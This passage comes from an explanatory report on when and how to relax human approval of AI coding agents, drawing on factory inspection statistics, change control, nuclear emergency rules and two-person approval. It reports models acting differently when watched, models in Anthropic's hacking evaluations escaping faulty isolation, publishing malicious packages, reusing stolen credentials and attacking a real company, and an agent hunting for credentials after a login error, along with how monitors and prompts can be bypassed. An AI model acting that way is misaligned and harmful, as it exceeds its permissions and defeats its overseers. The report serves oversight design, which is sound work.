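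The principle is hard to object to, since companies treat new employees in much the same way. But Cheng and colleagues don't specify how many successes demonstrate reliability, and their example of an agent that answers customers' emails is untested. The number of successes matters because a record that looks impressive to a tired person may be weak evidence of reliability.

### What a supervision scheduler does

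A scheduler of supervision is a program that decides how much human checking an agent's next actions will get. It takes in some measurements, compares them with thresholds and changes the oversight setting. An invented scheduler for the migration might look like this:

| Input | Threshold | What the scheduler does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's record on copying | 300 commands in a row with no known failure | Shows the engineer one copying command in ten, at random |
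| Risk of the action | Any deletion | Asks for her approval, whatever the record |
| Reviewer load | 40 prompts in the past hour | Makes the agent wait |
| Failures and changes | One known failure, or a new model, task or database account | Shows her every command again and sets the count to zero |

A failure here means an action the engineer would have refused if she had understood it, even if it did no damage.

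The scheduler needs some way to sort commands by risk. Hsu and colleagues propose twelve classes for financial companies, ordered mainly by how hard an action is to reverse. Reading data comes first, sending a message to a customer is hard to reverse, and moving money is irreversible. The last class covers creating other agents or giving them credentials, since this adds to what the agent can do. A company could let an agent earn exemption from prompts in the lower classes but never in the higher ones.

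Reviewer load is the input most likely to do harm. When the engineer is overloaded, a scheduler could skip some prompts or slow the agent down. Skipping prompts keeps the work moving, but it lets actions through unchecked whether or not they are safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* gives a reason to show a tired reviewer fewer actions, but that doesn't justify running the rest unreviewed. They can wait or go to a reviewer model.

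### Claude Code's repeated-block fallback

Claude Code already has a simpler automatic rule, which can only tighten supervision. If the reviewer model in auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the harness pauses auto mode and goes back to prompting the user. Neither limit is configurable. The total covers the whole session and resets only when it reaches 20 and triggers the pause.

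Suppose the engineer switches to auto mode at 2 a.m. and goes to bed without giving an approval that names the live database, so the reviewer model blocks the migration. After three blocks in a row, the system goes back to asking her for permission, and the next request goes unanswered until she wakes up.

Anthropic says repeated blocks usually happen because the reviewer model lacks context about the user's infrastructure. The March error rates fit this explanation. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions at that time, so a well-behaved agent would get 20 needless blocks only after about 5,000 reviewed actions, and would almost never get three in a row by chance. But needless blocks aren't random, because a reviewer that doesn't recognise a company's server will block every command that touches it. A person can quickly clear up that sort of misunderstanding, so asking one after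 three blocks seems sensible.

However, the count only includes actions that the reviewer model catches, so an agent whose dangerous actions look ordinary never triggers the fallback. Returning to auto mode is also very easy, because the user only has to approve the action in the prompt. Anthropic is right to leave the decision to relax supervision to a person, but this is another case where approving one action grants much broader permission.

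When a program runs the agent with nobody at the screen, there may be no prompt to fall back to. In that case the blocked action doesn't run, the agent carries on with its other work, and the session continues no matter how many actions are blocked. Anthropic treats a missing verdict more strictly than a refusal here, since Claude Code can end the agent's turn if the server returns no verdict for ten responses in a row.

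### Switching rules from factory inspection

Manufacturers have used rules that both relax and restore checking for more than sixty years. In acceptance sampling, an inspector judges a batch of goods, called a lot, from a random sample. The parties first agree on an acceptable quality level, such as 1% defective, and the inspector rejects a lot if its sample contains too many defective items. The results also determine how closely the inspector checks the lots that follow. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) gives these switching rules:

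| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened inspection | The inspector rejects 2 lots out of 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | The inspector accepts 5 lots in a row |
| Normal to reduced | The inspector accepts 10 lots in a row, their samples contain few enough defects, production is steady, and reduced inspection is "considered desirable" |
| Reduced to normal | The inspector rejects 1 lot, production becomes irregular, or other conditions warrant it |
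| Tightened to no acceptance at all | The inspector rejects 5 lots in total under tightened inspection |

Reduced inspection uses much smaller samples, so a supplier has to do better than the acceptable level to qualify. *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics*, by Brown and Rutemiller, reproduces some of the limits. If the acceptable level is 1% and the inspector has sampled between 500 and 799 items from the ten lots, at most 2 may be defective. A supplier whose defect rate is exactly 1% would average between five and eight defective items in a sample of that size.

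Someone also has to agree to the reduction. The 1989 text is vague about who, perhaps because it was meant for contractors who do their own sampling. The previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), requires that "the responsible authority", who must be designated in a contract or similar document, consider reduced inspection desirable. Nobody has to agree to a return to normal inspection after a rejected lot.

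Later standards keep this asymmetry. The current international version, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), describes tightening as "automatic protection" for the consumer but lets the responsible authority decide whether to reduce inspection. Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, reduced inspection "may" begin if the government finds it desirable and is satisfied with the contractor's quality system, while normal inspection "shall" return when a single lot fails. In a US regulation on food containers, reproduced in LegalFix's *Normal, tightened or reduced on-line inspection*, a supplier's history "permits" reduced inspection but "requires" tightened inspection.

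Instron's *Acceptance Sampling*, a help page for software from a maker of testing machines, describes a version that uses a score. In simple plans that tolerate at least two defective items in a sample, a lot earns three points if it would also have passed a stricter standard. Otherwise, the score returns to zero. Inspection can be reduced once the score reaches 30, if production is steady and the responsible authority approves. Plans that tolerate at most one defective item give two points per accepted lot, so the supplier needs 15 good lots in a row instead of 10.

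Switching rules can't make up for samples that are too small to tell good suppliers from bad ones. Brown and Rutemiller calculated how the 1963 rules perform in the long run if a supplier's defect rate never changes. With the largest samples they examined for an acceptable defect rate of 0.4%, the inspector accepts 98% of lots from a supplier at exactly that rate and 13% from a supplier at three times that rate. With the smallest samples, the figures are 83% and 40%.

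They also proposed a simpler scheme that drops the limit on defects and counts only accepted lots. For most plans with this acceptable defect rate, the change made little difference. For the largest samples, however, it raised the share of lots accepted from a supplier at twice that rate from 44% to 64%. The obvious rule for relaxing supervision of an agent ("100 approvals in a row") also counts only successes, so it could have the same weakness.

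A factory inspector can reject a bad lot before anyone uses the goods, but an agent's supervisor usually lacks that chance. When a prompt is skipped, for example, a database command takes effect before the engineer can reject it.

### How much a clean record proves

If an agent fails with the same probability, p, on every action, its chance of completing n actions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is below 5% if p is larger than about 3/n. So after n checked actions with no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular disaster.

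After 300 actions without a failure, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 1%. The true rate may well be much lower, but the record doesn't rule out 1%, which at 2,000 actions a day would mean about 20 failures a day.

This assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same question applies to approval prompts. If reviewers catch only a share s of failures, the probability of a detected failure on each action is p × s. The clean record therefore limits p × s to about 3/n, and p to about 3/(ns).

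Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands that the researchers planted. If s, the share of failures that reviewers catch, is 0.136, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 clean actions is about 7%. That allows up to almost 150 failures a day instead of 20.

| Clean actions | Bound if reviewers catch every failure | Bound if they catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 22% |
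| 150 | 2% | 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 7% |
| 2,200 | 0.14% | 1% |

By 2 a.m. the engineer has 150 clean approvals, at about 38 an hour. That record is consistent with an agent that gets one command in seven wrong. At the same pace she would reach 300 at 6 a.m., when the migration is supposed to be finished, and 2,200 would take her nearly 60 hours. If approvals are the only evidence, a single night isn't really long enough to justify relaxing an agent's supervision.

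The 0.136 figure is only a stand-in for s, because the engineer has more to lose than the testers had and most failures are harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. A company could estimate its own s by planting test prompts. It could also raise s, without asking more of the engineer, by running a program that compares each batch of copied records with the originals. The program would catch most copying errors whether or not she had read the command. The same 150 commands would then be much better evidence, at least about copying.

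### Looking after every action

The 3/n rule works when someone fixes the number of actions in advance. An automatic rule would more likely check the record after every action and relax supervision as soon as the record looks good enough. Checking repeatedly makes it far more common to relax supervision by mistake.

If an agent fails 1% of the time and reviewers catch every failure, the chance that 300 actions chosen in advance are all clean is about 5%. But if the rule relaxes supervision whenever the latest 300 actions are clean, the agent can start a new run after each failure. It will complete a clean run of 300 after about 1,940 actions on average, and has roughly a 65% chance of doing so within its first 2,000. At 2,000 actions a day, an agent that the rule should have kept under supervision will probably be free of most prompts by the end of the first day.

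Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on weapons inspection during the Second World War, developed a test that allows a look after every observation. It compares two possibilities. Suppose a company would be happy to relax supervision of an agent that fails 0.1% of the time, would not want to for one that fails 1% of the time, and accepts a 5% risk of error in either direction. A clean action is slightly more likely from the better agent, by about 0.9%. A failure is ten times as likely from the worse one. Wald's test adds up this evidence, and in this case it amounts to a simple score:

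- Each clean action adds 1 point.
- Each failure takes away about 254 points.
- At 326 points the rule relaxes supervision.
- At minus 326 it concludes that the agent is the worse kind, and the test is over.

An agent with no failures therefore needs 326 clean actions, and one with a single failure needs about 580. A second failure ends the test unless the agent has completed at least about 180 clean actions by then. An agent that fails 1% of the time will pass at most about one test in 20, however often the program checks the score.

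This is hardly more demanding than requiring 300 clean actions in a row for an agent that makes no mistakes. But a mistake stops counting under the run-based rule once 300 clean actions have followed it, while it remains part of Wald's score. If a company restarted the test every time an agent failed it, the original problem would return.

Poor reviewers also make this test slower. If they catch 13.6% of failures, the agent needs about 2,400 clean actions instead of 326. There is also no guarantee for agents in between, so one that fails 0.4% of the time might or might not pass.

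Relaxing supervision leaves less evidence to trigger the rule that restores it if the agent gets worse. Suppose the engineer sees one command in ten and catches 13.6% of the failures among those. If the agent starts failing 1% of the time, it will take about 7,350 actions, on average, before she catches a failure. At 2,000 actions a day, that is nearly four days and more than 70 failures. Even a rule that restores full supervision after one failure takes effect only when the remaining checks catch one.

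### What breaks the inference

All of this arithmetic assumes that the next actions resemble the earlier ones. Often they don't.

An agent's track record belongs to a particular model, harness and set of tools. Hsu and colleagues would attach to each claim about an agent's reliability a list of changes, any one of which normally cancels the claim. These include a change of model or harness that can alter the tested behaviour, a move to a more consequential kind of action, and the removal of a critical control. They also mention a stricter option, in which the claim lapses after a set number of days unless someone renews it.

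Taken literally, the first of these would invalidate almost every record. Claude Code's version number rose by 19 between 28 September and 16 October 2026, about one a day, and at least two of those versions changed the default supervision for some sessions. Somebody has to decide which updates matter. For an overnight job, it is simpler to wait until morning to update.

**A changed task.** ISO's sampling rules apply to one producer using one production process, and a producer with two processes has to keep two records. In the migration, copying and deleting would need separate records. The formula counts 150 copying commands as 150 independent trials, but if they all come from one script, they may be closer to a single trial. A flaw in that script may have been present every time without showing, for instance because none of the first 150 batches contained a customer with two addresses.

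**Rare, severe failures.** Anthropic judged 0.8% of tool calls to be irreversible, so a run of 300 clean actions would contain two or three of them, far too few to justify less supervision. Showing with 95% confidence that a disaster happens less than once in 100,000 actions would take 300,000 clean ones, or 150 days at 2,000 a day. The Department of Defense warned that the plans in its 1989 standard don't suit products with only a few defects per million. The 1963 edition let the authority require inspection of every unit for critical defects, meaning those likely to endanger people or disable something like a ship. Hsu and colleagues likewise set minimum safety conditions that an agent can't offset with a good average. A scheduler should therefore never count clean actions towards letting the agent delete the old tables unsupervised.

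An agent can behave differently when watched without intending to deceive. Auto mode, for example, adds a nudge to keep working, so the agent's instructions change once the approval prompts are gone. A record from manual approval shows how the agent behaved under the old instructions, while people were correcting it.

A worse possibility is that a model can detect when people are checking its work and behaves well because they are. Developers already find that some models recognise when they are being tested. More clean actions don't help here, because even 300,000 watched actions only give an upper limit on the failure rate while somebody is watching.

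Random checks help somewhat. ISO's 2026 edition added a procedure that lets inspectors skip whole lots from a qualified supplier, provided they choose those lots at random. A scheduler could choose commands for review in the same way. The harness returns the same kind of result whether or not a person approved the command first, so the agent would have little basis for guessing which commands a reviewer will see. Any misbehavior would therefore risk being caught, although with reviewers who miss most failures, that risk may not be large.

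### Whether a person or a program should hold the switch

Researchers in aviation and driving have studied adaptive automation, in which work moves back and forth between a person and a machine as conditions change. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested whether temporary returns to manual control keep people alert. In a set-up like that of the 1993 flight-simulator experiment, automation monitored the engine gauges for faults. In the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions, some participants took over this monitoring for ten minutes. One group did so on a fixed schedule. In another, only those who had been doing badly at spotting faults the automation missed took over. Both groups caught significantly more of these faults after the automation resumed.

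In the second group's arrangement, a scheduler measures the supervisor instead of the machine. A coding agent's harness could do something similar by planting test prompts to detect when the engineer has stopped reading. It is less clear how the harness should respond. The participants in the simulator took over the work itself, whereas an engineer who gets more prompts may just press yes more often. Having her copy a batch of records herself, or compare one by hand with the original, would be closer to the experiment. Nobody seems to have tried this with people who supervise agents.

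Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use a probability model to argue that a machine should sometimes take control without waiting for a person's consent, for instance when a driver fails to respond to a hazard and there is no time to ask again. This is a good argument for letting a program tighten supervision. If the harness pauses the agent at 3 a.m. because a record count doesn't match, the engineer loses some time, but she could lose the records if the harness had to wait for her permission.

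The argument doesn't carry over to relaxing supervision, because fewer checks would rarely solve an emergency. But there is another reason to let a program relax supervision. At 2 a.m. the engineer wants to go to bed, so her consent is a weak safeguard. A threshold that somebody chose in advance, under no pressure, isn't affected by her fatigue and may well block a change she would have approved.

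Under the factory standards, a good record makes a supplier eligible for less inspection, but the responsible authority can still refuse. For an agent, this would mean that the engineer can't turn off the prompts before the agent reaches the threshold, and that reaching it doesn't turn them off automatically. The person who approves the change should preferably not be the one the prompts wake at night. Even a fully automatic rule involves a human decision, since whoever chose the threshold has already decided to reduce supervision under certain conditions, and a company should approve the rule with that in mind.

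If the company can't find anyone to give that consent at night, it is safer to use a program that can restore prompts but never remove them. The drawback is that a reliable agent will sometimes wait for a person who has nothing useful to add. For copying records, that delay may not be justified, and a company could reasonably let the program relax the prompts if an independent comparison checks every batch. Safety would then depend mostly on the comparison and very little on the agent's record of approvals.

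## Change control for a reduction in supervision

Comparing every batch of copied records can replace the engineer's approval only while the comparison program is running correctly. Somebody also has to turn the approval prompts back on before the agent starts deleting tables. Chemical plants, nuclear power stations and government computer departments handle temporary changes like this through change control, a procedure for requesting, assessing, approving and recording a change, and for reversing it if it is temporary. Their rules were not written for AI agents, but they cover a similar situation, in which someone with a job to finish wants to suspend a safeguard for a few hours.

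### Request and assessment

CM-3 is the control on configuration changes in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It appears in *Configuration Management (CM)*, a page from FedRAMP, which vets cloud services for US federal agencies. Under CM-3, an organisation decides which types of change need control, then approves or rejects each proposed change, explicitly considering security and privacy. It records its decisions and keeps the records for a set period. NIST's discussion of the control, quoted in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, mentions configuration settings, so a company could reasonably apply CM-3 to permission modes.

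DOE (2004), a handbook from the US Department of Energy, quotes a similar rule that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applies to plants with highly hazardous chemicals. Before making any change, the plant must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change needs to last and who must authorise it.

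The engineer might write in the request, "I have approved 150 commands since 10 p.m. and I'm no longer reading them properly". This is more useful than "to speed up the copying", because the approver learns that the existing safeguard has already weakened. The approver might then find a rested colleague to answer the prompts, which could be better than removing them.

Somebody then has to work out what could go unchecked. NIST makes this analysis a separate control, CM-4, and FedRAMP requires it even for a class of services that it exempts from CM-3. For the migration, the assessor would list the commands that nobody will see and work out the most damage they could do with the agent's database account. The 150 clean approvals are some evidence of how likely a failure is, but not of how bad it would be. If the account can only read the old tables and add records to the new ones, the worst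 result is probably missing or garbled copies, and the originals survive. If it can also delete tables, a faulty copying script could destroy the originals.

### Approval by someone else

CM-3 doesn't itself require the approver to be a different person from the requester. NIST leaves that to separate provisions. One puts security and privacy representatives on the body that decides, and another requires dual authorization. In its guidance on the chemical rule, OSHA (2020) suggests that the operations, maintenance and safety departments all approve a significant change. For a minor, well-understood change, it accepts a checklist that an authorized person has reviewed.

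The engineer cannot be the approver because she wants to go to bed. A manager she wakes at 2 a.m. also has a reason to agree, since he wants to go back to sleep. But he has one decision to make instead of 150, and he has to put his name to it.

Approval also has to come before the change. For its strictest class only, FedRAMP requires an addition to CM-3 under which software notifies the approvers, highlights requests they have not decided and blocks the change until they approve it.

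Under US federal regulations (eCFR), a company building a nuclear plant may change its quality-assurance programme and notify the regulator within 90 days, as long as the change doesn't reduce any commitment. A change that does reduce one needs approval first, but the regulator's silence counts as approval after 60 days. That makes sense for a regulator with 60 days to object, but a manager's silence shouldn't count as approval, because the manager may have slept through the call.

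### Compensating measures and time limits

A compensating measure is an extra safeguard that stays in place while the normal one is reduced. It should catch the failures that the assessment identified. In the migration, the comparison program would catch bad copies and a restricted database account would protect the originals. A log of every command wouldn't replace either, because nobody would read it until morning.

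OSHA's guidance warns that "temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes over the years", though it doesn't name any. It recommends that employers set and monitor time limits for temporary changes, which otherwise tend to become permanent, and make sure equipment and procedures return to their original or designed condition. The changes it covers include those to alarms and interlocks, which are devices that stop equipment when conditions become unsafe.

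Switching off approval prompts is a lot like switching off an interlock. The work continues, and nothing reminds anyone that the protection is gone. Because prompts annoy users, people have little reason to restore them unless they have been assigned to do so.

Time limits are awkward to set in current agent products, because the answers to Claude Code's prompts don't expire at a set hour. The company could instead end the database account's access at a fixed hour. The standing permission would remain, but the agent could no longer use it to copy anything.

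### A change record for the migration

OSHA's guidance lists what a typical change form contains, including the purpose of the change, its technical basis, safety considerations, duration and approvals. An invented record for the migration could look like this:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Request | The engineer, 2:05 a.m. She has approved 150 commands and no longer reads them properly. |
| What changes | No prompts for running tonight's copying script |
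| What stays the same | A prompt for every other command that needs one now, for edits to the script, for switching the website to the new tables and for any deletion |
| What could go unchecked | Missing, duplicated or garbled records in the new tables |
| What replaces the prompts | A program compares each batch with the originals. The agent's account can read the old tables and add to the new ones, and nothing else. |
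| Tests before the change | The account fails to delete an empty dummy table. The comparison program catches a planted error. |
| Approval | The on-call database manager, 2:20 a.m. |
| Time limit | When copying ends, or 5 a.m. at the latest |
| What ends it early | One mismatched batch, a failure of the comparison program, or any change to the script, the model or the account |
| What happens then | The account loses access, copying stops and an alarm wakes the engineer. |
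| Restoration | The engineer removes the permission and runs a harmless copy to confirm that a prompt appears. The manager signs the record. |

The 5 a.m. limit gives her more than two and a half hours of sleep and leaves an hour to switch the website under her own approval. The old tables can stay until the next day. The record keeps the prompt for edits to the script because the agent could otherwise rewrite the script and use its permission to run it for other actions.

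OSHA's rule, reproduced on omb.report, also requires a plant to inform and train the affected workers before it restarts the process. In the migration, anyone who takes over from the engineer needs to know that nobody has been approving the copying. Otherwise, they might assume that a person had checked every batch.

The record also helps anyone who disagrees with the decision. Surapani and colleagues want agent deployments to offer traceability, limits on what a person delegates, and a way to contest an agent's important actions afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably offer all three. In the morning, the head of security could use this record to identify the manager who accepted a single comparison program and object that one wasn't enough.

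### Checking that the protection exists

A complete change record can still be wrong about the system. Under NIST provision CM-4(2), an organisation checks after a change that the affected controls work as intended and produce the desired result. A running session can keep an old setting after the settings file has changed, so reading the file isn't enough. The tests in the migration record try the forbidden action to see whether something stops it.

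In 2026 Anthropic discovered that a compensating measure it had not checked was missing. The company measures how well its models can attack computers by giving them hacking exercises, and it deliberately runs the models without the safeguards that normally block such attacks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the exercise is properly contained, so the compensating measure was isolation from the internet. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in exercises built by an outside partner had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

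Anthropic described four incidents in its September assessment. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't start looking for incidents until July, after OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of a test. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs and missed the January case, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigator. By the time of the July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations then known to be affected, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

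Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Both explanations can be true, and Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended.

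The false statement in the instructions may have made matters worse, because a model that believes it has no internet access can mistake a real company for part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the configuration is wrong. Similarly, the engineer should tell her agent to leave the old tables alone instead of telling it that it can't reach them.

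Anthropic also wants testers to verify the isolation before every exercise and to have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision. It acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

The incidents also provide some evidence about which compensating measures to trust. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the reviewer model from auto mode would have blocked two of the three. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A program that compares database records is harder to mislead this way because it doesn't read the agent's explanation.

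Verification can fail when people don't believe the results. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its model training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems and allowed a repaired environment back only after a new certification. But human reviewers had dismissed some of its automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer than necessary.

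### Emergencies

Staff at a nuclear power station may not normally depart from its licence conditions and technical specifications. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed letting operators do so in an emergency (NRC, 1982), and the resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), is still in force. The action must be reasonable and immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and there must be no obvious way to provide adequate or equivalent protection within the licence. Under 50.54(y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand. The newer Part 53 reactor rules (eCFR) keep the same test and also set a minimum rank for the approver.

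Some people in the nuclear industry were unsure who decides whether to depart from a licence condition or technical specification when a manager more senior than the operator is present. In *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the NRC proposed to clarify that the decision then passes to the manager, who needs neither an operator's licence nor the operator's agreement. An industry template had required both people to agree, and the NRC answered that plants may choose this but don't have to.

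The template's version seems better for agents. A head of IT may outrank the database manager without knowing which tables hold the only copy of the customer records. The minimum rank is the part most worth copying, because it establishes in advance who can decide in an emergency at 3 a.m.

The conditions would rule out most reasons people have for reducing supervision of an agent, such as being tired or wanting the website back by 6 a.m. A better candidate for an emergency would be an intruder deleting customer records when the company's agent could lock the stolen accounts faster than a person could approve each step. Even then, disconnecting the database might protect the records without reducing supervision, in which case the rule's last condition would require the company to do that instead.

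IT departments have their own emergency procedure, called break-glass access after the glass pane over a fire alarm. They keep a powerful account in reserve for when the normal route fails. One person can usually open it alone, but doing so alerts others, and the person must justify it afterwards. The nuclear rule requires approval before the action, while break-glass access relies mostly on later review. Tarleton State University's *CM-3*, its version of the NIST control, calls for a change procedure that covers emergency changes and exceptions, so emergency changes follow different steps but are still subject to the procedure.

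Reviewing break-glass access afterwards deters a person who will have to explain herself to her manager, but it is much less likely to deter an agent, and it can't restore a deleted table. The access should therefore go to a person who does the emergency work herself or approves each step. The company should also keep the password where the agent can't find it, because Anthropic has seen an agent respond to a login error by searching for other credentials.

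### Reductions that nobody requests

Change control works best when a change takes some effort. Replacing a valve in a chemical plant takes long enough for someone to ask for the paperwork. In Claude Code, the engineer can change modes with a keystroke, and the agent could then run dozens of commands before she could fill in a form.

Supervision can be reduced without anyone at the company deciding to reduce it. An engineer may gradually stop reading prompts without submitting a change request, or a vendor's update may change the default mode. OSHA's guidance counts "computer program revisions" as changes, and NIST's control CM-2 calls for organisations to review their standard configuration whenever they install or upgrade a component. A company that applied either rule to its agents would have reviewed Claude Code's switch to auto mode in September, even though none of its staff had proposed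 it.

Under NIST's CM-3(7), an organisation reviews its systems at set intervals for unauthorised changes that bypassed the procedure, but none of FedRAMP's classes requires this. For agents, the records needed for such a review may already exist. OpenAI can export Codex's user prompts, approval decisions and tool results to a company's own logging system, where the company could search for sessions in which someone approved 50 commands within two seconds each. That wouldn't prove the person had stopped reading the commands, but it would be a good reason to ask them how they were reviewing them.

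A log entry comes too late if the agent has already done the damage. For live databases, it is safer to block less supervised modes in advance, so that the keystroke for switching to them has no effect until someone approves the change. Anthropic is building similar controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### Approving classes of change in advance

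One objection is that this process is too bureaucratic for 2 a.m. If the engineer has to complete eleven entries and wake her manager, she may prefer to keep pressing yes without reading. Supervision would then be just as weak, with no comparison program to compensate and no record of the change.

A company can address much of this by approving whole classes of change in advance. OSHA's rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which means swapping a part for an equivalent one. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a nuclear plant can make changes without prior approval if they don't require an amendment to its technical specifications and don't meet any of eight criteria. The criteria include a more than minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident, and the possibility of a different type of accident.

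The criteria separate copying from deletion quite well in the migration. With the restricted account and the comparison program in place, dropping the prompts for copying should add little risk. Dropping them for deletions would make a different type of accident possible, so it would need its own approval. The comparison with a nuclear plant is imperfect, because a plant measures each change against a detailed safety analysis and most companies have nothing like that for their agents. They would be partly guessing whether an increase is "minimal".

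OpenAI's internal rules for Codex are a simple form of advance approval. They allow common, harmless commands to run outside the sandbox without an approval prompt, and they can include a written reason. For example, one rule lets the agent view proposed code changes because this only reads information. The rule's author could consider it carefully because no half-finished job was waiting for an answer.

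*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that run networks and computer systems, proposes a more thorough approach, in which a company would write a contract for each level of autonomy. Each contract would cover the tools the agent may use, the evidence and independent checks it needs, limits on what it runs, and duties to reverse and audit its changes. Reducing supervision would then mean moving between two levels that the company had already assessed. The contracts are the survey's own proposal, which it doesn't count as tested evidence. The survey also found that the evidence for adequate safeguards is fairly strong for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete for agents that change configurations. Advance approval is therefore easier to justify for reading a database than for writing to one.

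For the migration, the company could have completed most of the record a week earlier, leaving only the start time and the engineer's name blank. At 2 a.m. a program would run the two tests, turn off the copying prompts if both passed, and notify the manager, who could object but wouldn't have to get up. The procedure would take the engineer only a few minutes. The advance approval should have its own expiry date, and if engineers use it for every migration, the company should stop treating it as an exception and assess it as the normal setting.

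## Requiring two people to approve

In the engineer's change record, a manager she has just woken is the only person who approves the reduction. A two-person rule would require two qualified people to approve it before it took effect. How much the second approval adds depends on whether that person checks anything independently.

### What the rule requires

The US military applies a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), a version since replaced, aimed to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon. It required both people to have a reliability certificate, safety training and a formal assignment to the task. Each also had to know the task's safety requirements and be able to spot a wrong step promptly.

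NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, which also contains CM-3, has two versions of the two-person rule for computer systems. AC-3(2) requires two authorized people to approve a command before it runs, but doesn't require either of them to understand it. CM-5(4), which covers changes to a system, requires both people to have the expertise to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and makes both accountable for it. NIST presents AC-3(2) mainly as protection against dishonest insiders, and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. A company that worries more about an agent's mistakes than about dishonest staff should follow CM-5(4).

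NIST treats separation of duties as its own control, AC-5. The control divides work between roles so that nobody can abuse a power without an accomplice. For example, the people who administer access shouldn't also administer the audit records. If the engineer is also an Owner who can lift a ban on auto mode, someone else should control the log that records the change.

In practice, people use "two-person approval" for several different arrangements:

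| Arrangement | How it would work for deleting the old tables | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint approval | The deletion stays blocked until the engineer and the database manager have both approved it. | Both may trust the same wrong information. |
| Independent second review | The manager works out which tables should go before he sees her answer. | It takes longer, and he has to know the database. |
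| Ban on approving one's own request | The engineer asks, and someone else with authority decides. | Perhaps only one person has checked the request. |

Joint approval limits what one person can do alone, and a ban on self-approval addresses a conflict of interest, but neither guarantees that anyone reviews the request carefully. A company can combine all three, and for the old tables it probably should, since the engineer and the manager both have a reason to approve.

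### Pull requests written by an agent

Coding agents are already subject to rules like these when they submit a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy for such agents. At the second-highest level, a person judges only the finished result, such as a pull request, instead of approving each step, so it matters more who gives that one approval.

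According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a developer assigns work to Copilot, her approval of the resulting pull request doesn't count towards the number a project requires, so another reviewer has to approve it. Otherwise she could have Copilot write a change and approve it herself without anyone else looking at it. The rule applies only in projects that require approvals.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer model by default stops the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved. It also blocks comments that would trigger another program to merge the pull request. This requirement is weaker than GitHub's rule, because the human who approves could be the user who set the task.

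The block also doesn't cover code pushed straight to the project's default branch, usually the main version of the code. Anthropic lets the agent do this as long as the content breaks no other rule, and a direct push creates no pull request for a human to approve. Anthropic notes that the code-hosting service's branch protection still applies. A company that wants a second person to see every change should therefore set that requirement in branch protection, where it holds whatever mode the agent is in.

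GitHub also holds back a project's automated jobs, such as tests, on Copilot's changes until a person approves them, because those jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. Since March 2026, project administrators have been able to turn this check off to get test results sooner, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains. One administrator's decision then affects every later change by Copilot. If a company can require a second approver in only one place, it should probably do so for settings like this rather than for individual changes.

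### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In 2026 Amazon twice disputed news reports that blamed AI tools for its outages. One report concerned a December 2025 interruption to a service that customers use to track cloud spending. According to The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervention. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could have caused the same trouble with any tool. Both accounts can be true, because an unsupervised agent does more damage when its permissions are too broad.

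Amazon added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. If any colleague can approve a request, the reviewer may not know enough to judge it.

The other dispute followed four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website within a week in March 2026. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote in an internal email that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

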